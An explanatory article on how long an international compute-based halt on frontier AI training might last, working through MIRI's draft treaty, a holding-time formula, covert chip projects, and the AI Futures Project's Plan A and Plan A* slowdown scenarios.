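# Quantitative estimates of how long a compute-based AI halt could hold

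## What a chip-based halt is and how its length is calculated

A chip-based halt is a proposed international stop to the training of more capable general AI systems. Governments would enforce it by controlling the specialised chips that such training needs. Its supporters mainly want to postpone superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks) until somebody knows how to build it safely. Most versions rely on consolidation, which moves AI chips into declared data centres where inspectors can monitor their use, and a legal limit on the computation used to train any single system.

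Both measures weaken with time because researchers find ways to train equally capable systems with less computation, chips get cheaper, and some chips stay hidden from the inspectors. Eventually someone outside the controls could train a dangerous system. A halt's holding time is the number of years from its start to that point. Published estimates range from a few years to several decades, and much of that spread comes from a few inputs to one short calculation.

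### Compute, algorithms and chips

A large AI model is a network of hundreds of billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers. To train it, computers pass enormous amounts of data through the network and repeatedly adjust the numbers slightly to improve its output. This arithmetic is counted in FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and the total number of FLOPs in a training run is its training compute.

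More compute has generally meant more capable models, and developers have bought a great deal of it. *Trends in AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and that xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, more than ten times as much.

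Developers also make models more capable by improving their algorithms and data. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. It is called catch-up progress when a larger model has already reached that capability. If the compute needed falls to a third in a year, a developer who uses this year's methods with the same amount of compute as last year gets a model that would previously have taken three times as much. The developer's effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, has tripled.

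The usual reference for computing power is Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format. An H100-equivalent is that much computing power on any chip. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million to train. The estimate relies on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI warns are often vague.

Chips are the only one of these ingredients that governments can count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons: large clusters of chips are detectable, their owners can deny other people access to them, their output is easy to quantify, and a few companies dominate key steps of their manufacture. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography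 machines that the process requires. The finished chips are also concentrated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

Algorithms and trained models have none of these properties. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap drive. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, also notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can afterwards run on a cluster of only a few. Controls are therefore easier to apply before training, when the targets are large and conspicuous, than afterwards, when they would have to reach almost everywhere.

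Compute is a workable stand-in for dangerous capabilities, which would make more sense to limit directly but can't be measured before a model is trained. Developers can estimate compute before a run begins, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that a developer with a given algorithm cannot cut compute without also losing capability. If algorithms improve, however, developers can train more capable models under the same compute cap.

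### The MIRI draft agreement

Several proposals build on this reasoning. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs beyond a critical threshold. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists the capacities authorities might need: restricting training, inference (running finished models) and post-training (further training of an existing model).

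The usual reference point is a November 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

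The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP require a report in advance and written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Anyone may train below 10^22 FLOP without permission. People may keep using models that predate the agreement, and may modify them with up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (roughly $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) must be in a declared facility that is open to inspection. The draft also includes research restrictions, which are legal limits on work that makes general AI training more efficient, because a cap on compute alone would not limit progress from better algorithms.

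These are low limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times what the draft would allow. A training run at the limit costs around a million dollars. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher, so a world that adopted the limits would be gambling that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train either one with the algorithms and data of the day.

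The chip limit determines how quickly a permitted private cluster could reach the training limit. Scher and colleagues assume an 8-bit number format, which doubles the H100's speed, and chips that do useful work half the time, settings they describe as realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s, the largest private cluster allowed, would then perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. Running continuously, they would cross the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP in 730 days.

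An even lower chip limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect that a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and that one with 10,000 would probably be fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 chips "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

### The holding-time formula

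The basic estimate of holding time needs three inputs:

T = ln(G) / (ln a + ln h)

T is the holding time in years. G is the gap at the start of the halt, meaning the compute that a dangerous training run needs divided by the compute that an unmonitored actor can assemble. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of a each year, so a = 3 means the requirement falls to a third. Better hardware multiplies the actor's computing power by h each year. The gap therefore shrinks by a factor of a × h each year and reaches 1 when (a × h)^T = G. Taking logarithms gives T = log G / log(a × h).

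The largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, can perform 10^24 FLOP in about 730 days. If danger begins at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the gap G is 500. With a = 3, the rate Scher and colleagues use, and no gain from hardware (h = 1), the gap closes in ln 500 / ln 3, or about 5.7 years.

The figure of 5 × 10^26 operations is illustrative. It is roughly the size of the largest runs of 2025, which did not produce a catastrophe, and the true danger threshold could be far higher or, with better algorithms, lower. The current frontier is already higher. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training*, cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

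Errors in G have only a modest effect on the holding time, because the formula uses the logarithm of G. Moving the danger line from 5 × 10^26 to 10^27 lengthens the holding time from 5.7 to 6.3 years, and each further factor of ten adds 2.1 years at a = 3. MIRI's optimistic hardware settings matter little for the same reason. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply that each chip delivered a bit over half the useful operations that MIRI assumes, and at that rate the holding time in the example is 6.2 years. Halving the permitted cluster to eight H100-equivalents, a revision that Scher and colleagues consider, would add less than eight months.

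The rate a affects T far more. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 per year, and at 60 the same 500-fold gap closes in a year and a half. T grows without limit as a approaches 1.

The value of h depends on what limits the actor. A group that stays under a cap of 16 H100-equivalents gains nothing from better chips, since a chip twice as fast uses up twice as much of the allowance. A group short of money benefits from better chips, so its h is the yearly growth in price-performance (computing power per dollar of hardware), which Epoch AI puts at 1.49 since 2023. That value reduces the example's result from 5.7 years to 4.2, although a halt that also restricted chip development could slow the growth.

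In the example, the actor can start a successful two-year training run after 5.7 years, so the model is finished after 7.7 years. The actor could finish slightly sooner, after 7.3 years, by waiting for better algorithms and then training for less time. The run length that finishes soonest is 1 / (ln a + ln h) years, which is about eleven months at a = 3 and h = 1. Epoch AI similarly finds that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile for commercial developers if algorithms improve threefold and hardware 1.35-fold a year. Estimates that don't state the run length can therefore differ by a year or two even when their other assumptions are the same.

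This calculation assumes that *a* keeps its pre-halt value throughout the halt, but it may fall. Research restrictions would stop some of the work that drives algorithmic progress, and a shortage of chips for experiments might slow the rest. Analysts express the effect of the shortage as a slowdown factor, which is how many times longer the same advance in capability takes after a cut in compute. If a slowdown factor of five applied to algorithmic progress from the first day of the halt, the 5.7 years would become 28. When one estimate is a few years and another is decades, the first thing to check is whether they assume different slowdowns.

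### How the same cluster came out at 1,981 years

When MIRI presented the draft online, a commenter objected that the limit of 16 chips was too strict. The commenter assumed that the largest existing runs used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and that each chip could perform 10^15 operations a second, at 50 per cent utilisation, and calculated that 16 H100s would need 1,981 years to repeat such a run. The arithmetic is correct, and the result is fairly close to what Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 implies, since 246 million H100-hours would take 16 chips about 1,750 years.

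A member of the MIRI team replied that the 8-bit format would be the better assumption, which halves the figure to about 990 years. The team member added that most of the remaining disagreement came from the target, because the reader was asking about 5 × 10^26 FLOP while the draft prohibits anything above 10^24.

The larger difference between 990 years and 5.7 comes from the algorithms. 990 years is about 500 times as long as 730 days, so the reader's calculation contains the same 500-fold gap as the worked example. The reader closed that gap by running the same chips for longer with the methods of 2025, whereas the formula assumes that methods improve threefold a year and that the run starts later. Waiting six years would cut the run from 990 years to two, so in practice nobody would begin the longer run.

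The reader did allow for better algorithms when suggesting an alternative, which was that a limit of 64 H100s would keep frontier models out of reach for about 50 years even if methods became ten times as efficient. But at a = 3, a tenfold gain takes a little over two years. Another reply in the discussion made much the same objection, that the *past* 50 years had brought more than a tenfold improvement. To justify the 64-chip limit, one would have to argue that a halt nearly stops algorithmic progress. Some people believe this, but it needs its own argument.

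The reader also objected that the formula ignores memory, and that 16 chips do not have enough of it for a frontier training run. That is true of 2025 runs. But a run that needed 500 times fewer operations would probably use a much smaller model, so the memory shortfall should shrink as the compute gap does, though perhaps not at the same pace.

### Three different endpoints

Estimates of how long a halt could hold often mix three questions: when small actors could train a dangerous system, when a covert project could do so, and when the agreement itself would fail.

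A small actor, such as the one in the 5.7-year example, is a company, group or minor state limited to hardware it can buy without attracting notice. Small actors mostly depend on methods that other people publish, so their holding time depends heavily on a and on whether research restrictions work. It also depends on how small the actor is. Barnett's example of when compute governance becomes infeasible is when someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, which makes the 16-chip cluster 48 to 160 times as powerful as a home computer. At a = 3, that difference adds 3.5 to 4.6 years to the holding time. Estimates for home computers will therefore be longer than estimates for half a million dollars' worth of chips, even if all their other assumptions are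 the same.

A covert project is a secret, usually state-backed, effort to train advanced AI in breach of a halt. It starts with a much smaller gap. On MIRI's settings, 1,000 hidden H100s would perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in two years. That is an eighth of the illustrative danger line of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and algorithms improving threefold a year would close the gap in 1.9 years. With 10,000 hidden chips, the project would reach the line in about 19 months using the algorithms available on the first day. The number of chips that escape consolidation and the chance that intelligence services find them can therefore matter more for a covert project than the pace of algorithmic progress. Barnett observes that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, which could also make it hard for a government to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

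The agreement could also fail while every hidden cluster is still too weak to matter. Barnett lists several political dangers, including states that refuse inspection, leaders who will not enforce the rules, and a war between the United States and China. The formula has no term for any of these, but they are still connected to it. As algorithms improve, inspectors have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and more intrusive inspections make it more likely that some state will refuse them.

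MIRI's draft lets a state withdraw after twelve months' notice, during which the coalition may act to remove the state's capacity to pursue superintelligence. If that failed, the remaining delay could be very short. Epoch AI estimates the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Under the same assumptions as before, a site of that size would perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about four days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that decommissioning the chips and chip factories would give others much more time to intervene, because a state that broke away might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to leave the chips running under supervision because existing AI models are economically valuable, and they rely on verification and the will to enforce it to compensate for the shorter time to intervene.

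## The case that chip limits alone last only a few years

MIRI does not expect the chip limits in its draft to hold for long by themselves. Scher and colleagues start from the estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. The largest cluster that inspectors can safely ignore then shrinks just as fast, so Scher and colleagues conclude that verification could last only a few years before becoming draconian. They therefore add research restrictions, and want the combination to be able to last decades if necessary.

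### How quickly the chip limit shrinks

To keep the same assurance that a limit of 16 H100-equivalents gives at the start, inspectors would have to lower the limit to about five chips after one year, two after two years and little more than half a chip after three. Within five years the limit would fall to the computing power of a single home computer. Scher and colleagues are unsure that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

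The training limits weaken at the same rate. After 4.2 years, a training run of 10^22 FLOP, which anyone may do without permission, would achieve what took 10^24 FLOP when the agreement began.

Inspectors could instead leave the limit at 16 chips and let the safety margin shrink, as in the 5.7-year example. But MIRI doubts that they could reliably find clusters that small. If the smallest cluster they could reliably find had 100 chips, the initial gap would be 80-fold instead of 500-fold and would close in four years. Threefold annual progress therefore implies that chip limits alone would last only a few years, at least if the danger line is near the illustrative 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

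Barnett, who also works at MIRI, gave a shorter figure in August 2026, saying that governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI progress for more than "a few months". Barnett gives no calculation for this figure. At 60-fold progress a year, the top of the range Barnett cites, the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall almost eightfold in six months, while at threefold it would fall by a factor of 1.7. Restraining AI progress may also be a stricter standard than preventing dangerous models, since better algorithms would keep improving the models that people can legally train, even if nobody got near a dangerous one.

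### Steady gains, jumps and new paradigms

Scher and colleagues divide the danger from continued research into three parts, and the calculation above covers only one, the steady gains they call the "fast grind". These gains at least come with plenty of warning, because the authorities could watch the trend and see the agreement becoming unstable.

A sudden jump in algorithmic progress might come with almost no warning. Scher and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that most language models now use. They cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. A jump of that size early in the halt would shorten the 5.7-year example to 3.9 years. Scher and colleagues also worry about a discovery that makes much better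 use of inference or fine-tuning, since the draft lets people run and modify existing models.

The steady trend may consist largely of jumps, which would make a threefold average a poor guide to any particular year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents extrapolated evidence that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, and the other was a new balance between model size and the amount of training data. The gains from both grow with the scale of training. This somewhat helps a halt, because a group confined to small runs would gain less from such a change than a company with a giant data centre.

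The remaining danger is that somebody builds advanced AI by a method other than deep learning. Scher and colleagues think that such methods would probably use far less compute, and that their agreement would not survive if one succeeded. They also note that current AI systems need much more data than people do to learn, which suggests that far more efficient algorithms are possible. Nobody has a good way to include such a breakthrough in the holding-time formula, because it would reduce the gap by an unknown factor on an unknown date.

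### How the draft would restrict research

The draft would ban or control research on more efficient training, training spread across many sites, paradigms other than machine learning, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. Member states could not fund, host, teach or publish the banned research, wherever it took place.

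The draft's list of approved methods for monitored training runs, which MIRI calls a whitelist, would help inspectors notice violations. By default it would include all the major known techniques. Developers would submit their code before a run, and inspectors would check it against the list, probably with automated tools. MIRI explains in a post on covert projects that an unlisted technique would be evidence of banned research.

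This should slow both steady gains and jumps, because many new methods need a large test before anyone can rely on them. A covert project could not run a test above 10^22 FLOP on monitored chips without revealing its method, although it could still use hidden chips. MIRI accepts that this is a gamble, because 10^22 FLOP must remain too little to train a superintelligence, whatever illicit researchers discover.

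The draft also relies on few people being able to do the research. MIRI puts the number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors credited on six leading models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and got 2,708. Allowing for companies that don't publish contributor lists, they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The group that matters most may number in the hundreds. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge amount of compute.

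Governments could interview these researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside former AI laboratories. They could also pay the researchers to do other work. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects.

These measures work least well against research into new AI paradigms. Scher and colleagues concede that such research might involve only a few researchers with commonly available hardware. If they never ran a large training job, neither the whitelist nor the chip limit would catch them, and the authorities would have to depend on informants and intelligence agencies.

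### What the restrictions might add

Chip limits would slow research a little even without a ban, because researchers use chips to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s. MIRI calculates from the same data that about two-thirds needed less computing power than 16 H100s, so the draft's chip controls would block only about a third.

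For the research ban, MIRI guesses in the same post that algorithmic progress would fall to perhaps 33 per cent of its current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI. It calls its numbers here "uncertain gut estimates".

The table applies these figures to the 500-fold gap from the earlier example. The assumptions are that every innovation is worth the same, that a 33 per cent rate means each year brings a third of the usual logarithmic gain, and that the two effects multiply when they occur together.

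| What slows research | Yearly fall in compute needed | Holding time | Time lost to one 7.2-fold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0-fold | 5.7 years | 1.8 years |
| Chip limits block a third of innovations | 2.1-fold | 8.5 years | 2.7 years |
| The top 500 researchers stop | 1.4-fold | 17 years | 5.4 years |
| Both | 1.3-fold | 25 years | 8.1 years |

On MIRI's numbers, a halt could last more than two decades, but only if both the chip limits and the research ban work as hoped from the first day. Each breakthrough also shortens the halt by more years when ordinary progress is slower. A ban that stopped most routine research but missed one discovery as important as the transformer would lose about eight of its 25 years.

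MIRI's figure of decades comes from an estimate of how much time people might need. Scher and colleagues think alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, could take decades to solve, so they want a halt that could last that long. They admit that keeping the agreement going for as long as necessary "may not be practical". The few-years figure is calculated from a measured trend, whereas the claim that research restrictions can extend the halt to decades is a judgement about how well those restrictions can be enforced.

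That judgement is hard to check because MIRI has not settled what it would police. In its post on covert projects, MIRI says it has no good operational definition of restricted research and has not chosen an overall approach to verification. In the online discussion of the draft, a team member said they had no good answers about the details of its article on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, from search warrants to reviews of training code, but takes no position on which research to prohibit. Some of the 28 are not ready to use. MIRI considers whistleblower protections the easiest to introduce because they need no new technology.

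The estimate for 500 researchers also assumes that humans do the research. The MIRI post said in November 2025 that, as far as its author knew, AI systems were not yet good enough to drive progress. The think tank IFP reports that by July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP interprets their letter as implying that the companies are close to fully automating that research.

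If they are right, watching a few hundred people would achieve much less. The draft lets everyone keep using existing models because those of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. If models could already replace researchers when a halt began, the halt would have to control how people used them, even on small clusters, as Barnett warns.

### Pauses with fewer participants

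Scher and colleagues also estimate what narrower agreements would achieve. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Both figures describe the leaders' current head start, which Scher and colleagues take from a comparison of countries by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. They don't measure how long a halt would hold, because a company that reaches today's frontier has not yet built a dangerous system, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer that would take. The head start does explain why MIRI wants worldwide enforcement, since the followers in these scenarios already have chips and nothing stops them from buying more.

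MIRI is more optimistic about restraining a state that stays outside a global agreement and has little compute. It says such a state would need "many years of research" before better algorithms could cancel the coalition's advantage in chips. The coalition would refuse to sell it chips or chipmaking machines, and the state's existing chips would gradually wear out. Member states would also prosecute their own citizens for helping it.

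MIRI gives no calculation for this, but a rough one is possible. A state with 1,000 H100s only has to reach the danger line, which on the earlier assumptions would take 1.9 years, or a little under six if progress ran at a third of its present rate. With 10,000 chips, it would need no new research. Matching Colossus 2, which has 1,500 times the computing power of 1,000 H100s, would take 6.7 years at threefold progress a year, and probably longer if the state had to do the research alone, but it does not need to match a coalition that has stopped training frontier models. So "many years" is plausible only for a state with very few chips or very poor researchers, unless the coalition intervenes by force or sabotage, which the draft allows.

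The shortage of talent could also work against the coalition. MIRI acknowledges that even a few researchers moving abroad would give an outside programme a disproportionate boost. One commenter asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from hiring defectors and buying up chips that nobody could legally use. A MIRI researcher replied that there would be no glut of unused chips, because people could still run existing models on monitored chips, and that governments would try to keep chips and experts from cartels much as they do with weapons of mass destruction. The researcher conceded that the problem was "non-trivial".

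### The cost to alignment research

Another critic in the discussion objected that banning AI research would badly slow the alignment work that the halt is supposed to make time for, because alignment researchers benefit from plenty of compute and from capable models, which they use as assistants and as experimental subjects. The critic agreed that the world *might* need to halt for decades but said the draft conflates this with the claim that it *will* need to. The critic preferred to keep developing models for as long as people could show that the models were under control.

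Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Their draft would let the coalition's technical body exempt safety evaluations and other work it considers safe, even above 10^24 FLOP. They also doubt that more capable models would help enough, because early systems might be unable to solve the alignment problem, and systems that could solve it might be too dangerous to build before it is solved. They accept that a very cautious developer might succeed this way but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

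The exemptions answer only part of the objection, because the critic wants stronger models than the draft would normally allow to be trained. How much this matters depends on how much alignment research would slow down. If the research ban tripled how long the halt held, from 5.7 years to 17, alignment researchers would get more done during the halt only if they worked at more than a third of their previous pace.

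## The case that scarce compute could hold for fifteen to thirty years

MIRI's few-year estimate assumes that algorithms will keep improving quickly unless governments restrict research. A more optimistic view is that a shortage of chips would greatly slow that improvement. Researchers often have to test an idea on models of several sizes, because some ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one. On this view, an actor with few chips would also be slow to find algorithms that need fewer of them.

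Half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue would have been possible with eight H100s, which is some evidence against the claim that a chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress. But that count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. If the most valuable innovations are the ones whose benefits show up in large training runs, a shortage would slow progress more than the count suggests.

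An actor with too few chips to discover new methods may still be able to copy them. A hidden laboratory with a thousand chips can read the papers of a company with a million. For scarce compute to hold for decades, either research must slow down everywhere, or the methods that others discover must be of little use without a lot of chips.

### Plan A

The most detailed plan of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors call it Plan A and present it as a recommendation, not a forecast. They differ from MIRI in what they want the time for. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that they think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it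 down until the world is ready.

Plan A is therefore a managed slowdown rather than a halt. It begins with a temporary shutdown, during which the two countries move nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side can inspect. Companies then resume training more capable models, under a ceiling that both governments raise together. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the governments stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts. They then use AIs at that level to work on alignment until they are confident enough to go further.

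The year 2040 is when the authors would choose to end the slowdown, not an estimate of how long the controls could last. Alexander's account contains two such estimates. A covert project using chips that inspectors missed would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Small actors would take longer, but Alexander expects that "academic-grade hardware" could eventually be enough to train a dangerous system, and wants the plan finished before that becomes pressing, "before a few decades are up".

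The paper's unusual response to copying is to make companies publish all their research, though not their trained models. It predicts that companies would then invest less in algorithms, because they have less reason to pay for discoveries they cannot keep to themselves. Regulators would also steer companies towards improving their models with larger training runs, which are no use to anyone without chips. Dean has conceded on a podcast that regulation would have to do the "load-bearing part" of slowing algorithmic progress, because publication alone might not discourage enough research.

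### How long a covert project would take

The covert-project model starts with the number of chips a state could hide. The project's supplement on the subject estimates that a competent Chinese effort that begins diverting chips a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a reader who quoted this passage gave the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The post's author replied that this figure does not yet account for detection.

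In one branch of the scenario, China attempts such a project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are used for AI research and development.

For the next input, the slowdown factor, the AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute makes the intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8. Most of that uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today.

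From these inputs and an estimate of the chance of detection, the team estimates a probability of about 10 per cent that a covert project reaches top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) undetected before 2040. TED-AI is the team's term for AI at least as good as top human experts across cognitive work. The team expects a covert project to have trouble staying hidden and to have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. The project also could not easily use the legal expert-level AIs for its research, because monitors would be watching how people used them.

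The 10 per cent is the chance that the covert project both stays hidden and is fast enough. The chance that it stays hidden, whether or not it is fast enough, could be a good deal higher.

In the branch itself, the covert project is too slow. One reader took the text to mean that it would reach TED-AI around 2043 and superintelligence about a year later. The controls take full effect in early 2030, and the scenario's unrestricted race reaches superintelligence in 2031. The reader asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do one year's work, especially when everybody else has to publish their algorithms. A member of the AI Futures Project did not dispute the dates and answered that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it. The member added that one of the main reasons for relying on larger training runs is to limit how many useful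 algorithms leak to such projects.

A rough calculation gives much the same dates. If every tenfold cut in compute slows progress sixfold, a thirtyfold cut slows it about fourteenfold. Work that would have taken the last year of the race then takes about 14 years, so a project that starts in early 2030 finishes in 2044. The calculation ignores leaked algorithms, which would speed the project up, and worn-out chips, which would slow it down.

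The 14-year estimate depends heavily on its inputs. It ranges from six to 22 years across the 80 per cent interval for the slowdown. The number of hidden chips matters almost as much. The supplement's median is three times the number of chips in the branch, and on this rule a project with three times the compute works 2.4 times as fast, so it would finish in six years instead of 14.

### Doubts about the estimate

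The AI Futures Project says that many people on its team "had different intuitions" about covert projects while writing and remain substantially uncertain. It thinks further work could improve the analysis a lot.

One assumption is that nobody steals the legal models. In the scenario, the participating countries quickly become confident that they can prevent theft of model weights, the adjustable numbers that make up a trained model. A covert project that obtained the weights of an expert-level AI in the mid-2030s would not have to spend until 2043 developing its own. According to the paper, the speed of this step is not essential, because the countries could stay paused until they were confident. But the plan does depend on the countries eventually agreeing on whether theft is possible. The paper also calls for better limits on what a covert project could gain from distillation, the training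 of a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

The result also depends on when the deal begins. In the scenario, it begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding, a milestone that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) calls Automated Coder. The team would be much more worried about covert projects if the deal began at that milestone or later.

The scenario gives a covert project a "less than 10%" chance of victory, from which the AI Futures Project concludes that such a project would not be worth attempting. A reader raised a different objection, that China might gain from signing the deal and cheating anyway, because the deal would slow America down even if the covert project failed. This is a good reason to expect more attempts. It does not raise the chance that any one attempt succeeds, although a government that expects to benefit either way might put more effort into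 it.

### What changes under a full halt

The 10 per cent figure would not apply directly to a halt, mainly because it only covers the years to 2040. In Plan A, a covert project that needs until 2043 has lost, since the participating countries have their own superintelligence by then. Under a halt, nobody else would build superintelligence first, so the covert project could continue. If it stayed hidden and kept to the branch's dates, it would reach TED-AI about 13 years after the controls took effect. The halt would then hold against a covert project of this size for roughly 13 or 14 years, at or just below the bottom of the fifteen-to-thirty-year range.

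A halt might slow the covert project, because companies operating legally would no longer publish frontier advances and there would be no new expert-level models to steal or misuse. But it could also make detection harder. The AI Futures Project expects that by 2040 the countries in its scenario would be very confident that no covert project existed, thanks to lie detectors and to AI systems that can inspect a facility without revealing its secrets. A member of the team gives such lie detectors about a two-in-three chance of appearing in the scenario, where AIs as good as top experts help invent them. A halt that stopped short of such AIs might not have the lie detectors. The team thinks inspectors would very likely find a project with 500,000 chips even without them, but is less sure of this.

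The estimate also assumes that dangerous AI is still well beyond the systems of 2025, so that building it would take years of research or vastly more compute when the controls begin. With MIRI's hardware settings, 500,000 H100s would perform the illustrative 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. If that much compute were enough for a dangerous system, the covert project could start training at once, and slow research would not delay it.

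### Plan A*

The figure of fifteen to thirty years comes from "Plan A*", a variant of Plan A that someone proposed in the online discussion of *AI 2040*. The proposer was apparently on the staff of Lightcone, which runs the forum where the discussion took place, and had worked on the scenario for months. Plan A* keeps much of Plan A but reverses its main policy, which is to build many more data centres while trying to hold back algorithms. It would instead heavily restrict the supply of compute and let research on algorithms continue, because its proposer expected a shortage of chips to slow that research substantially.

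The proposer thinks that "in many" possible worlds this would gain 15 to 30 years "on its own". The comment gives no calculation, so the range is one informed person's judgement. Another participant in the discussion called Plan A* one of about five plans that could compete with the scenario's own plan.

Plan A* handles the copying problem more simply. If everyone is short of chips, the published research that a covert project or small actor could copy also arrives slowly. The AI Futures Project says such a plan would also be easier to enforce, and would like someone to write a full scenario for one. It would also address a criticism by Tom Davidson, who compares the extra chips in Plan A to "dry tinder" because companies could quickly use them for the research the deal had held back if it collapsed.

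Another commenter on the scenario gave a practical reason for controlling chips instead of algorithms. The commenter imagined an American regulator with 200 employees trying to decide whether an Indian company had published enough detail about a new training dataset, while other complaints piled up and rival companies copied the technique. By the time anybody understood the problem, the method would be everywhere. The commenter doubted that this kind of regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, but trusted governments much more to control chips and factories, which are physical objects. Plan A acknowledges a version of this problem. It says that it is unclear how much limiting large experiments would slow software progress, and that governments may need to limit overall compute instead if the slowdown is too small.

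The AI Futures Project's slowdown estimate gives a rough idea of how severe the shortage would have to be. If the controls began when an unrestricted race was one year from superintelligence, as in the scenario, stretching that year to between 15 and 30 years would require cutting research compute roughly 30- to 80-fold. That would leave the whole world with between 2.5 and 6 million of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents, or about two to four data centres the size of Colossus 2. Governments could avoid destroying the rest if they used it to run existing models under supervision and kept researchers from using it, but Plan A* would then depend on monitoring again.

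Starting earlier would require a much smaller cut in compute. With three years of unrestricted progress left, a cut of about 8- to 19-fold would be enough for the same 15 to 30 years. This assumes that the slowdown estimate for an intelligence explosion also applies to the years before one, when human researchers do more of the work.

### Kokotajlo's worry about a hidden cluster

The commenter who distrusted algorithm regulation wanted to go further than Plan A* and dismantle the chip industry, destroying its factories, its lithography machines and many existing chips. Kokotajlo replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that if everyone else's chips were gone, a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could be the most powerful in the world. Under Plan A, the same cluster would give a covert project little strategic advantage, because the legal data centres would be so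 much larger.

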